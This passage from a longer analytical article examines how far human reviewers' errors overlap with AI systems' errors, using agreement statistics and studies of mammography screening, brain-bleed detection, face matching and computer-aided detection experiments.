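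The method also works for a person or model that only picks an answer, by giving that answer a probability of 1. Suppose the table's 1,000 cases are questions with four options, and the person and the model chose the same wrong option on 20 of their 50 joint errors. Observed agreement is 0.87, expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or 0.813, and CAPA is 0.30. CAPA would be 0.46 if all 50 wrong answers matched and 0.20 if none did. Error consistency is 0.44 in all three situations. With only two options, there is only one way to be wrong, so CAPA without probabilities is the same as error consistency.

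Goel and colleagues use two pairs of models to illustrate the value of probabilities. In the first pair, one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and the other gives them 51% and 49%. They choose different answers, although their probabilities barely differ. In the second pair, one model gives the options 99% and 1%, and the other gives them 51% and 49%. They choose the same answer with very different confidence. Observed agreement under CAPA is about 0.5 for both pairs, whereas comparing only final answers would give 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

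The assumption about wrong options is questionable, because exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, counting how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. In the example, that rate is 40%, compared with 33% if each model picked a wrong option at random. The paper raises a related problem with this measure, since some wrong answers are closer to being right and accurate models may prefer them. Matching errors can therefore come from a tempting option as well as from similar training.

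### Dependence once the truth is known

Conditional mutual information leaves out the agreement that arises only because both parties are right. It looks at cases with the same true answer, and measures how much one party's answer reveals about the other's. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, give the formula:

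CMI = Σ p(y) × Σ p(m, h | y) × log [ p(m, h | y) / ( p(m | y) × p(h | y) ) ]

Here y is the true answer, m is the model's answer and h is the person's. The fraction compares how often a pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if m and h were independent given y. If they are independent, every fraction is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0.

Suppose every case in the table contains a fault, and each party either finds it or doesn't. The conditional mutual information is then 0.09 bits. It would be 0.47 bits if the two failed on exactly the same cases. The measure also works with many categories and can detect patterns such as both parties mistaking huskies for wolves. However, it can't be negative, so a pair that fails on different cases more often than chance predicts also scores above zero. Researchers have to look at the counts to see whether the dependence makes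 the overseer better or worse.

Kerrigan and colleagues needed this check because their method for combining a person's answer with a model's assumed that the two were independent given the correct answer. They found very little dependence in one set of photographs, and more in another as added noise made the images harder. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) makes a similar assumption and defends it for easy cases, where human mistakes are rare and mostly random. That defence is weakest for hard cases, where overseers are most needed.

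Another approach puts the difficulty of each case into the statistical model. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does this for groups of language models by making each model's errors depend partly on a hidden factor common to them all. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, applied the idea to people and a machine. The data recorded whether five readers and an AI program had each detected a cell nucleus at 1,144 places in microscope images of breast cancer. Every place has an unknown detectability, d, which affects both the readers and the program. In simplified form:

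log-odds that a reader detects the nucleus = α + d + effects specific to that reader

log-odds that the program detects it = β + λd

The constants α and β set how readily the readers and the program detect nuclei in general. The larger λ is, the more closely the program's detections follow what readers find easy. Olayinka's model estimated that the program would agree with a new reader on 52.8% of the places without the shared term and 57.9% with it. The reader and the program can agree and both be wrong, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

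The shared term can explain only the overlap that comes from detectability. When Olayinka allowed for further dependence between the program and the readers, the estimate ranged from about 41% to 64%, and the data couldn't determine which value was right. In simulations where this dependence differed between two ways of working, the models' 95% intervals for the difference in agreement never contained the true value. One would expect such a difference in dependence if people defer to a machine in one condition and can't see its answer in the other, so a term for shared difficulty can't replace an experiment that controls what people see.

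### Reference standards with the same blind spot

Suppose a panel of the person's colleagues sets the reference standard for the 1,000 cases in the table. On 40 of the 50 joint errors, the panel makes the same mistake as the person and the model, so the study records both as correct. Joint errors drop from 50 to 10, the conditional miss rate from 50% to 17%, and error consistency from 0.44 to 0.11. The overseer then looks much better at catching the model's errors than they really are.

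A study's design can make it impossible to count joint misses. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, tested an AI program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, on scans of 3,316 patients. Radiologists had originally read these scans without the program. If the program and the radiologist's report agreed, the researchers treated their answer as correct, so an embolism that both missed could not be counted as a miss. Reviewers examined only the 95 scans on which the two disagreed, and found that the program had missed 23 embolisms and the radiologists 60.

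Langius-Wiffen and colleagues point out that joint misses wouldn't have affected the comparison between the program and the radiologists, but they could greatly affect estimates of how well one checks the other. The radiologists appear to have caught every embolism that the program missed, because the study couldn't detect an embolism that both missed. If 30 of the 2,588 scans that both called clear had contained an embolism, the program would have missed 53 in total, and the radiologists would have missed 57% of those.

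*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes two biases that apply here. Incorporation bias occurs when the test's result is part of the reference standard. Diagnostic review bias occurs when the people setting the standard know the test's result, which can affect how carefully they look. In the embolism study, the agreed answers became the standard, and the reviewers of the other 95 scans could see both the radiologist's report and the program's output.

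The distortion can be large even when the reference is a separate test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a made-up example in which a test detects 80% of infections, and the reference detects 50% with no false alarms. If their misses are independent, the test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected people, the measured sensitivity rises to 96%. In that case, the test misses 200 of every 1,000 infected people, but the reference also misses 180 of those, so the comparison reveals only 20 of the test's misses.

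Many studies of medical AI are open to this problem. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI programs that look for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 34, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the program analyzed, or the reviewers couldn't establish what it was. When researchers compared ordinary digital X-rays with tissue from human cadavers, readers of a single X-ray detected only 27% of the lesions. If a lesion doesn't show on the X-ray, the program and a panel of human readers will probably agree that the tooth is healthy.

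Alkhattab and Bokhary describe a commercial system whose sensitivity was 92.3% when measured against a consensus reading of the same image, and 47.9% when measured against a three-dimensional scan that specialists read without knowing the system's answer. Other differences between the two evaluations may explain part of the gap, but the gap is so wide that the first figure is a poor guide to how much disease the system finds.

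Shared errors also make statistical corrections less reliable. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the errors of the test and the reference were correlated. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* reports that wrongly assuming errors are independent biases the results, but is still much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

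*JABER* (2026) is a method for checking labels in data that people and AI models have annotated. When judges agree on a label, the method considers two explanations, that the label is correct or that the judges share a bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgements arrive. This can work only if some of the new judgements come from judges without that bias.

### Difficulty, small numbers and artificial cases

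Even with a perfect reference standard, a measure of overlap doesn't show what caused it. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) graded the difficulty of 60 cancers in the British mammography trial by the share of the 50 readers who missed each one without the program's marks. The program detected 82% of the 45 easier cancers, and the readers, excluding the six most skilled, detected 90%. For the 15 harder cancers, the figures were 27% and 29%. A difference in difficulty this large can create much of the overlap by itself, as in the earlier example with easy and hard cases.

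Whether to correct for difficulty depends on the purpose. A hospital estimating how many cancers both parties will miss shouldn't correct for it, because a missed cancer is equally harmful whatever the reason. A hospital choosing a remedy should compare cases of similar difficulty to find what else the two have in common. But if all the readers have learned the same misconception, the cases it affects will look difficult, and the correction will also remove the effect of common teaching. Grading difficulty by how much people disagree, as Kohli did, has another flaw, because a case that everyone gets wrong in the same way looks easy.

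Joint errors are also scarce, which makes estimates imprecise. With 50 misses out of the model's 100 errors, the 95% interval for the conditional miss rate runs from 40% to 60%. A study of 100 cases with the same proportions would have five misses out of ten errors, and an interval from 24% to 76%. Klein and colleagues estimate intervals for error consistency by repeatedly resampling the original cases, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score each time. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 cases. When they applied the method to published comparisons of people and image-recognition models, the general gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

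An audit that requires strong evidence can reject a clinician and a model even when their errors are independent. Under the rule that Amoei and colleagues suggest, a hospital must adjudicate more cases or restrict the model's use if the interval for the joint error rate includes the limit of 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

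Researchers can get more errors to study by adding faulty or difficult cases, but people may then behave differently. A third of the mammograms in the British trial showed cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. Readers who expect to find cancer that often may search harder and rely less on the program when it flags nothing. Selection can also make a test too easy. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Analysis for Pleural Effusion Detection on Thoracic Ultrasound* found a high risk of bias in patient selection in all five studies it reviewed, partly because researchers had excluded poor-quality scans. A person and a program may be most likely to fail together on those scans.

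Researchers can directly measure how many errors an overseer catches by planting errors in a model's output. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with an AI system that rates videos of teaching. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the planted errors that were four points off, but only 29% of those that were two points off. Because the researchers chose these errors, the overall miss rate of 56% may not hold for the system's own errors, which may cluster on videos that experts also find hard to rate.

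### Reading the same cases twice

To separate influence from shared difficulty, the earlier pair of mammography experiments compared two groups of readers, who may have differed in other ways. Researchers can avoid that problem by having the same person judge each case once unaided and once with the model's output. Suppose the person in the table takes another look at the model's 100 errors, this time with its answers on screen:

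| | Right with the model's answer | Wrong with the model's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong unaided | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The person misses 50% of the errors unaided and 65% with the answers on screen. The 15-point increase is the net influence of the answers. With them on screen, the person misses 20 errors they caught alone and catches 5 they missed alone.

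The net figure is more reliable than the 20 and the 5, because people sometimes change their minds when they see the same case again. In Olayinka's data, readers agreed with the program on about 54.7% of places both with and without on-screen suggestions from a different system. Yet 19.6% of the paired readings switched between agreement and disagreement, 515 one way and 503 the other. The readings without suggestions came first, so the suggestions, growing experience or ordinary inconsistency could all have caused the switches. Having people judge some cases twice without suggestions would show how often they switch anyway.

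The British mammography trial avoided the problem of a fixed order by randomising the order of the two readings separately for each reader. The outcome of every case was already known. Of the 60 cancers, 20 were found only after screening had missed them, and experts who re-examined the mammograms classified them as screening errors. A reference standard based on the original screening decisions would have counted these women as healthy.

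The trial found no significant average effect, but each reader judged every case both with and without the marks, so Povyakalo and colleagues could check whether the effect varied with reader skill and case difficulty. With the marks, the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones. A comparison of averages would not have shown this drop. However, Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs for skill and difficulty after seeing the data, and the drop was measured in only six readers and 15 cancers, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 25.7 points, so it needs confirmation in a new trial.

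Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to audit clinicians working unaided first, then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. If both audits use the same cases, this order prevents clinicians from remembering the model's answers during the unaided reading, but they benefit from practice in the assisted one. Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-way count, even an unaided one, for clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

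## Cases judged separately by people and by AI

When a person and an AI system judge the same cases without seeing each other's answers, any overlap in their errors beyond chance comes from cases that are hard for both or from similarities in what they were taught. Breast screening offers the best evidence of this kind, because screening programmes keep old mammograms and cancer registries record which women were later diagnosed with breast cancer. Researchers can run a new AI system on mammograms that radiologists read years ago and check both sets of readings against the registry records.

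These comparisons depend on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after readers have cleared a woman's mammogram and before her next screening is due. Some showed on the mammogram, but the readers overlooked or dismissed them. Others were too small to see or hadn't started growing.

### A million Norwegian mammograms

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial AI system on mammograms that ten Norwegian centres took between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had read each one independently, without AI. Screening found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 surfaced as interval cancers within two years. If the AI flags the 3% of examinations that it scores as most suspicious, the cancers divide as follows:

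| | AI flagged | AI did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 4,871 | 1,106 | 5,977 |
| Interval cancer | 344 | 1,468 | 1,812 |
| Total | 5,215 | 2,574 | 7,789 |

The radiologists missed 57% of the cancers that the AI missed (1,468 of 2,574), but only 6.6% of those it flagged. If their errors had been independent, the radiologists and the AI would both have missed about 599 cancers, so the actual number was about two and a half times as high. The error consistency is 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap.

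The result depends on the share of examinations the AI flags. At 1%, there are 1,665 joint misses and the conditional miss rate is 43%. At 10%, joint misses fall to 1,120 but the conditional miss rate rises to 72%. As the AI flags more examinations, it catches the easier cancers first, so the ones it still misses are harder for people too. Comparing two AI systems by conditional miss rate is therefore fair only if both flag the same share of cases.

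Very few of the AI's misses were obvious to people. The radiologists had found 107 cancers among the 70% of examinations that the AI rated least suspicious, but both radiologists had given a suspicion score of at least 3 out of 5 to only 12 of them. These 12, from more than a million examinations, are the kind of strange machine mistake that a human checker should easily catch. The same group of examinations also contained 625 interval cancers.

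### How many could anyone have seen?

A conditional miss rate of 57% overstates how badly the radiologists did, because it includes tumours that no reader could have seen. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour had later appeared. The images came from tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that shows the breast in thin layers. The reviewers found obvious signs of cancer in 8 cases, subtle signs in 10 and non-specific signs in 9. In the other 19, they saw nothing at the site that warranted a recall.

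An AI system marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases. It did so for 10 of the 18 cancers with obvious or subtle signs, but for only 1 of the 19 with no visible signs. Both the original readers and the AI missed the other 8 cancers with obvious or subtle signs.

Reviewers find signs of cancer more easily when they know where the tumour was. To avoid this problem, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, mixed the images of Swiss interval cancers with 90 normal mammograms and did not tell the three reviewers where the tumours were. The reviewers recommended further tests for 37 of the 119 cancers that the AI could also process. The AI gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 19 of those 37 and to 11 of the other 82. Those 11 make up 13% of their group, the same share as among women without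 breast cancer, so they may be false alarms about women who happened to develop cancer later.

There is better evidence that AI sometimes picks up signs that people can't. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (Moshina and colleagues) examined 120 interval cancers to which an AI system had given its highest score on ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. The AI had marked the right place in 93 of them. Four radiologists thought that only 25 of the 93 might have been visible at screening, and in 37 they saw nothing that warranted a recall. So many correct marks are unlikely to be luck. But the study included only cancers with the highest AI score, so it can't show how often AI finds what people can't see.

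The two reviews allow a rough correction to the Norwegian figure. Among the interval cancers that the AI failed to locate, or scored below 50, the reviewers saw signs in 8 of 30 in one study and 18 of 89 in the other. If similar shares of Norway's 1,468 joint misses were visible, radiologists would have missed between 21% and 26% of the visible cancers that the AI missed. The same correction reduces their miss rate on cancers that the AI flagged to about 4%. Radiologists would therefore still be five or six times as likely to miss a visible cancer that the AI missed as one it flagged. These are rough estimates because the AI systems, images and thresholds all differed.

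### Which cancers count

The choice of cancers can change the answer completely. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women from five British screening services. They followed the women for 39 months, long enough to include the next round of screening. The AI detected 91.3% of the cancers that screening had found, 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of those that came to light at the next round. Those percentages give approximate counts:

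| Cancers counted | AI misses | Also missed at the original screening | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 76 | 0 | 0% |
| Those plus interval cancers | 328 | 252 | 77% |
| Those plus next-round cancers | 919 | 843 | 92% |

Each row describes the same AI and the same human decisions. The readers look like perfect overseers in the first row because it counts only the cancers they found. The last row includes many tumours that may have been invisible or absent three years before anyone found them. The middle row is the most useful, but it needs the same correction for visibility as the Norwegian figure.

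An AI system can flag the right woman without locating her cancer. When the Google system flagged an examination that preceded an interval cancer, it picked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact lesion only 58% of the time. If it had pointed to the wrong spot, a radiologist following up might have found nothing and cleared the patient. A count that required the system to locate the lesion would add some of these cases to the joint misses.

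Researchers can also choose cases in a way that hides overlap. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) started with 1,829 examinations that radiologists had read without AI, then picked out cancers on which the AI and at least one reader disagreed. The AI had missed 15 of these, and a person had missed 11. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those a person missed. This suggests the two had different weaknesses, but a sample chosen for disagreement can't show how often both miss the same cancer. The researchers also counted a cancer as missed by people if just one reader had failed to recall the patient, even if others had recalled her.

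*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026) is a pilot study in which 35 readers and an AI system judged the same 30 cases. All 30 showed calcifications, small deposits of calcium that are usually harmless but can be a sign of cancer. The AI was wrong on 7 cases and most of the readers were wrong on 6, but only one case was in both groups.

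The small overlap is weak evidence of different weaknesses, because independent errors would have produced an average of only 1.4 shared cases. The error consistency is −0.08, and one more shared case would have raised it to 0.12. With so few cases, the pilot can't rule out a moderate overlap. The researchers also chose the AI's cutoff using its results on these same 30 cases, which could have changed which ones it got wrong. And they counted a case as a human error only if more than half the readers got it wrong, so the pilot gives little information about how a particular reader would do.

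### AI as a third reader

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study was prospective, meaning that researchers added the AI to a working screening programme instead of running it on old images. Two radiologists and an AI system separately judged each mammogram. If any of the three flagged it, the case went to a discussion to decide whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that the study included 55,581 women and found 269 cancers.

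*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that two radiologists and an AI together found 269 cancers. The two radiologists alone found 250 of them, while one radiologist and the AI found 261. The AI found 19 cancers, or 7% of the total, that neither radiologist had flagged. The second radiologist found 8 that the first radiologist and the AI had both missed.

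*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study of 15,356 women in Germany. Of the 115 cancers found, both the AI and the radiologists flagged 92, the AI alone flagged 10 and the radiologists alone flagged 13. Adding the AI raised detection by 9.5%. The paper also describes an earlier study by Ng and colleagues, in which an extra AI reader raised detection by 7%.

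These studies show that AI can catch cancers that two people miss, but they can't be used to count joint misses because, as in the embolism study, nobody checked the cases that no reader had flagged. The two radiologists therefore appear to have caught all 13 of the AI's misses. An average single reader would have missed four or five of the 13. Even that figure understates how often a single reader misses the same cancers as the AI, since each of the 13 was in the study only because at least one of its two readers had found it.

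If the AI's errors and the radiologists' errors were independent, the other counts would imply that all three missed only one or two of the same cancers (10 × 13 / 92, or 1.4). Past results from the German programme suggest far more. Lehnen and colleagues cite figures showing that double reading detected about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If that rate still held, the radiologists, who found 105 cancers, would have missed another 41 to 45. The AI found 10 of those, which would leave 31 to 35 that all three missed. The conditional miss rate, meaning the share of the AI's misses that the radiologists also missed, would then be just over 70%.

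That estimate is close to the 72% in Norway when the AI flagged 10% of examinations, compared with about 8% for the German AI. Like the Norwegian figure, it includes invisible tumours, and it also assumes that the readers in this study were typical of the programme. But the gap between 1.4 and more than 30 shows how misleading it can be to assume independence when nobody has followed up the unflagged cases.

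The AI led to 10 more cancers being detected, but it also increased the number of cases for discussion from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of women recalled by 149, from 689 to 838.

People also have to accept what the AI has found. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren and colleagues (2026) had 22 readers settle 8,732 cases from two of the British services that needed a final decision. The readers overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women who later developed cancer. In Norway, 147 interval cancers were among the 1% of examinations that the AI scored highest. At least one radiologist had already sent 51 of these for discussion, and 21 of the women had been recalled, tested and cleared. Readers had already noticed something in such cases, so another reader, human or AI, might not have changed the outcome.

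### Where their weaknesses differ

In the German study, the AI and the radiologists were good at detecting different kinds of cancer. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a hormone-sensitive type that tends to grow slowly. The AI detected 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often spread through the breast without forming a distinct lump, while an average reader detected 7. The 13 cancers the AI missed included four of the study's 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that doesn't respond to hormone treatment. Radiologists found all four. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to be wary of replacing both readers with AI, since the cancers it missed may have been more dangerous than the ones only it found.

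Differences like these may not carry over to another product, so a hospital can't assume that its own AI will have the same strengths. In van Winkel and colleagues' study, the cancers that the AI missed were smaller than those that people missed. But in the German study, the AI detected 36 of 39 tumours of up to 1 cm, compared with 28 for an average reader. The two studies used AI from different companies and selected their cases differently.

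One possible reason for the differences is that people and AI rely on different parts of the image. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) gave ten radiologists and a set of neural networks the same 720 examinations, blurred to varying degrees to remove fine detail. Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks worse at recognising calcifications. It also made the networks worse at recognising soft-tissue lesions such as lumps but did not affect the radiologists, so the networks must have been using fine detail that the radiologists ignored. Makino and colleagues considered this detail spurious for soft-tissue lesions. A network that relies on it could fail on images from a different machine, even if a person would read them easily.

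Radiologists may also have information that the AI lacks. They can often compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, and a change is suspicious even if the new image looks unremarkable. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* also examined 24 cancers that radiologists had found despite low AI scores. Reviewers classed 14 of them as new since the previous mammogram. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI did best against human readers at women's first screenings, when there were no earlier images. If AI systems learn to use earlier images, they will probably become more accurate, but radiologists will lose an advantage that helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

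Common teaching is harder to detect in these studies. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, adapted two AI models to Australian mammograms using 856 cancers, at least 729 of them found by screening. A model trained mostly on cancers that people have found might learn to rely on the same signs they do. Both models detected cancers less often when two radiologists disagreed about the location. Either common teaching or shared difficulty could produce this result, since a lesion with vague edges is hard for both people and models to locate.

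*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. If these percentages are applied to the numbers of cancers in Hovda and colleagues' study, the upgrade would raise the conditional miss rate from 56% to 72%. The AI improved almost entirely on cancers that people were already finding, as in the earlier hypothetical example where better training eliminated errors on easy cases.

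Developers can try to avoid this by training on cancers that people missed. Lehnen and colleagues report that the training data for the software in the German study included some of these cancers, but the software still missed cancers that the radiologists found. That study doesn't show whether training on missed cancers helped. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with missed cancers and one without, and compare them on interval cancers that reviewers consider visible.

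### When readers can see the AI: the MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Swedish MASAI trial, the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening. About 106,000 women had either standard double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI-supported group, the AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists could see the areas it marked as suspicious. The trial was designed to compare these two ways of screening, rather than separate judgements of the same mammograms by radiologists and AI.

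Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The trial gives good evidence that radiologists working with AI miss about as many cancers as two radiologists do, or fewer. Two radiologists also tend to miss some of the same cancers, so an AI system whose errors overlap with a radiologist's can still be a reasonable replacement for a second radiologist whose errors overlap just as much.

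Misses fell by less than the higher sensitivity suggests, though. With the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced before the next screening. Apart from chance differences between the groups, most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would otherwise have been found later, or never.

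MASAI can't show how much the AI's errors overlapped with the radiologists'. An interval cancer in the AI group might be one that the AI scored as low risk and a radiologist also missed, or one that the AI marked and a radiologist dismissed. In the first case, the radiologist might have found the cancer without seeing the low score, or a second reader might have found it if the AI's score had triggered a second reading. Running the AI on the control group's mammograms would help, since those radiologists never saw its output. Researchers could then compare how many cancers the AI and radiologists both missed in each group.

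Without such a control group, a high conditional miss rate is hard to interpret. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 mammograms that single radiologists at Johns Hopkins read with AI output available. The radiologists missed 15 of the 30 cancers that the AI failed to mark, and only 3 of the 175 that it marked. Some cancers may have been hard for both to detect, and the AI output may also have influenced the radiologists. The number of known misses also depends on how cancers are found. Half of the 18 missed cancers were found on MRI scans of women at high risk, and some of those might have stayed hidden for longer in a programme without such scans.

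### Brain scans, faces and photographs

Overlap also occurs outside mammography. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, examined 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, read each scan first, and a specialist read it again within a few days. The researchers later ran three AI systems on the scans to look for bleeding in the skull, and confirmed 176 cases.

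The best of the three systems, made by the company Aidoc, missed 17 of the 176 bleeds. The on-call radiologists missed 7 of those 17 (41%), but only 17 of the 159 that Aidoc's system found (11%). They missed 21 of the 64 bleeds that a second, less accurate system missed (33%). Although the radiologists missed a larger share of the bleeds that Aidoc's system missed, pairing them with it would leave 7 bleeds missed by both, instead of 21 with the second system.

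Aidoc also found 17 of the 24 bleeds that the on-call radiologists had missed, about as many as the specialists, who found 16. At least one AI system detected 8 bleeds that both the on-call radiologists and the specialists missed.

As in the German study, however, nobody checked the scans on which everyone agreed. The two radiologists and all three AI systems had called 3,517 scans clear, and the researchers accepted that as correct. If just five of those scans had contained a bleed, the on-call radiologists' conditional miss rate with Aidoc would rise from 41% to 55%, and the specialists' from 12% to 32%. Having experts review a random sample of those scans would have helped, but if so few contained bleeds, the sample might have needed to include most of the 3,517.

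The false alarms were less alike. One system mostly flagged a normal membrane between the halves of the brain, while another's false alarms were spread across many structures, about a quarter of them in brain tissue. Many of the false alarms were obvious to a radiologist, which suggests that people will often be better at rejecting an AI's false alarms than at finding what it misses. When Järlevi and colleagues estimated how well a person and an AI would do together, they assumed that radiologists would dismiss every false alarm, so real pairs might do worse.

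In face matching, more skilled overseers may also judge faces more like the algorithms they check. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes research by David Dobolyi and colleagues, who gave nearly 4,000 people a face recognition test and compared their judgements with those of six algorithms. The people with the highest scores agreed most with the algorithms about which faces looked alike. Accuracy alone could explain that agreement, so it doesn't show that these people and the algorithms make the same mistakes. A police force choosing someone to check an algorithm's matches would need to know how well each candidate spots the algorithm's false matches, as well as how they score on the test overall.

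Research on pictures of everyday objects has found much less overlap between human and AI errors. When Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020, they found that image-recognition networks made errors very similar to one another's but overlapped with people only slightly more than chance. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found consistent differences between human and AI errors even when the AI had learned from human labels and was more accurate than people. A simple method of combining a person's answers with an AI's did better than people alone, AI alone or two AI systems together.

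The contrast with mammography is most likely due to how much evidence the images contain. A person can usually recognise a dog in a picture, so when a network gets it wrong, the error tends to come from how the network processes the image. Many missed cancers leave only a faint trace that neither a person nor a program can easily use. Kerrigan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the dependence between people and models was greater when the researchers added noise to the photographs. People should therefore be good at catching an AI's mistakes when the right answer is easy to see, and much worse when the image is ambiguous, as it is for most of the cancers that AI misses in screening.

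## Experiments in which the reviewer sees the machine's answer

Experiments can show how people respond to an AI system's answer if people judge the same cases both with and without seeing it, but many experiments omit the judgments made without it. Running the system on cases that people have already judged can't show how they would respond, because those people never saw its answer.

### Mammograms with and without a computer aid

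*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports the two mammography experiments mentioned earlier. The team originally planned only the first, in which 20 British readers judged 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, with marks from a computer-aided detection (CAD) program. The team chose the cases so that the program failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. The readers detected only 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% when readers used the same program in the earlier British trial. The team then gave the same cases, without the marks, to 19 other readers to find out whether the program had misled the first group or the cancers were unusually hard to detect.

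The program could fail on a cancer by leaving the image unmarked or by marking only the wrong places. Subtracting the readers' success rates from 100% gives these miss rates:

| Cancers | Number | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 34% | 47% |
| Left unmarked | 9 | 54% | 79% |

Without the aid, readers missed 43% of the cancers on which the program had failed [(11 × 34% + 9 × 54%) / 20], but only 10% of those it had marked correctly. This gap of 33 percentage points reflects the fact that some cancers are harder for both readers and the program. With the aid, readers missed 61% of the cancers on which the program had failed [(11 × 47% + 9 × 79%) / 20]. The program apparently caused the extra 18 points. A hospital that tested only assisted readers might blame the program for the full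 61%, although most of those misses would have happened without the aid.

The 18 points may be an overestimate. The team recruited the unaided readers after seeing the first group's results, so it couldn't assign people to the groups at random. The group with the aid also missed more of the correctly marked cancers. That difference could be due to chance, but this group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone, since it also recalled fewer healthy women (10% compared with 14%). If that reluctance added 9 points to its miss rate on every kind of cancer, the program's effect on readers when it failed drops to about 9 points. On the other hand, the group with the aid probably wasn't less skilled, since it included 12 radiologists and the other group only six. The gap was also widest, at 25 points, on unmarked images, where the lack of a mark would be most reassuring.

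Some of the cancers may have been invisible on a mammogram. Six experienced readers looked at them again, knowing where each tumour was, and the team used their answers to class six of the cancers as probably undetectable. The program had failed on all six cancers. Leaving them out lowers the miss rates on the program's failures to 38% without the aid and 53% with it. For unmarked images alone, the rates become the 46% and 67% quoted earlier. The effects of shared difficulty and of the aid's influence are both slightly smaller after this exclusion, but both remain.

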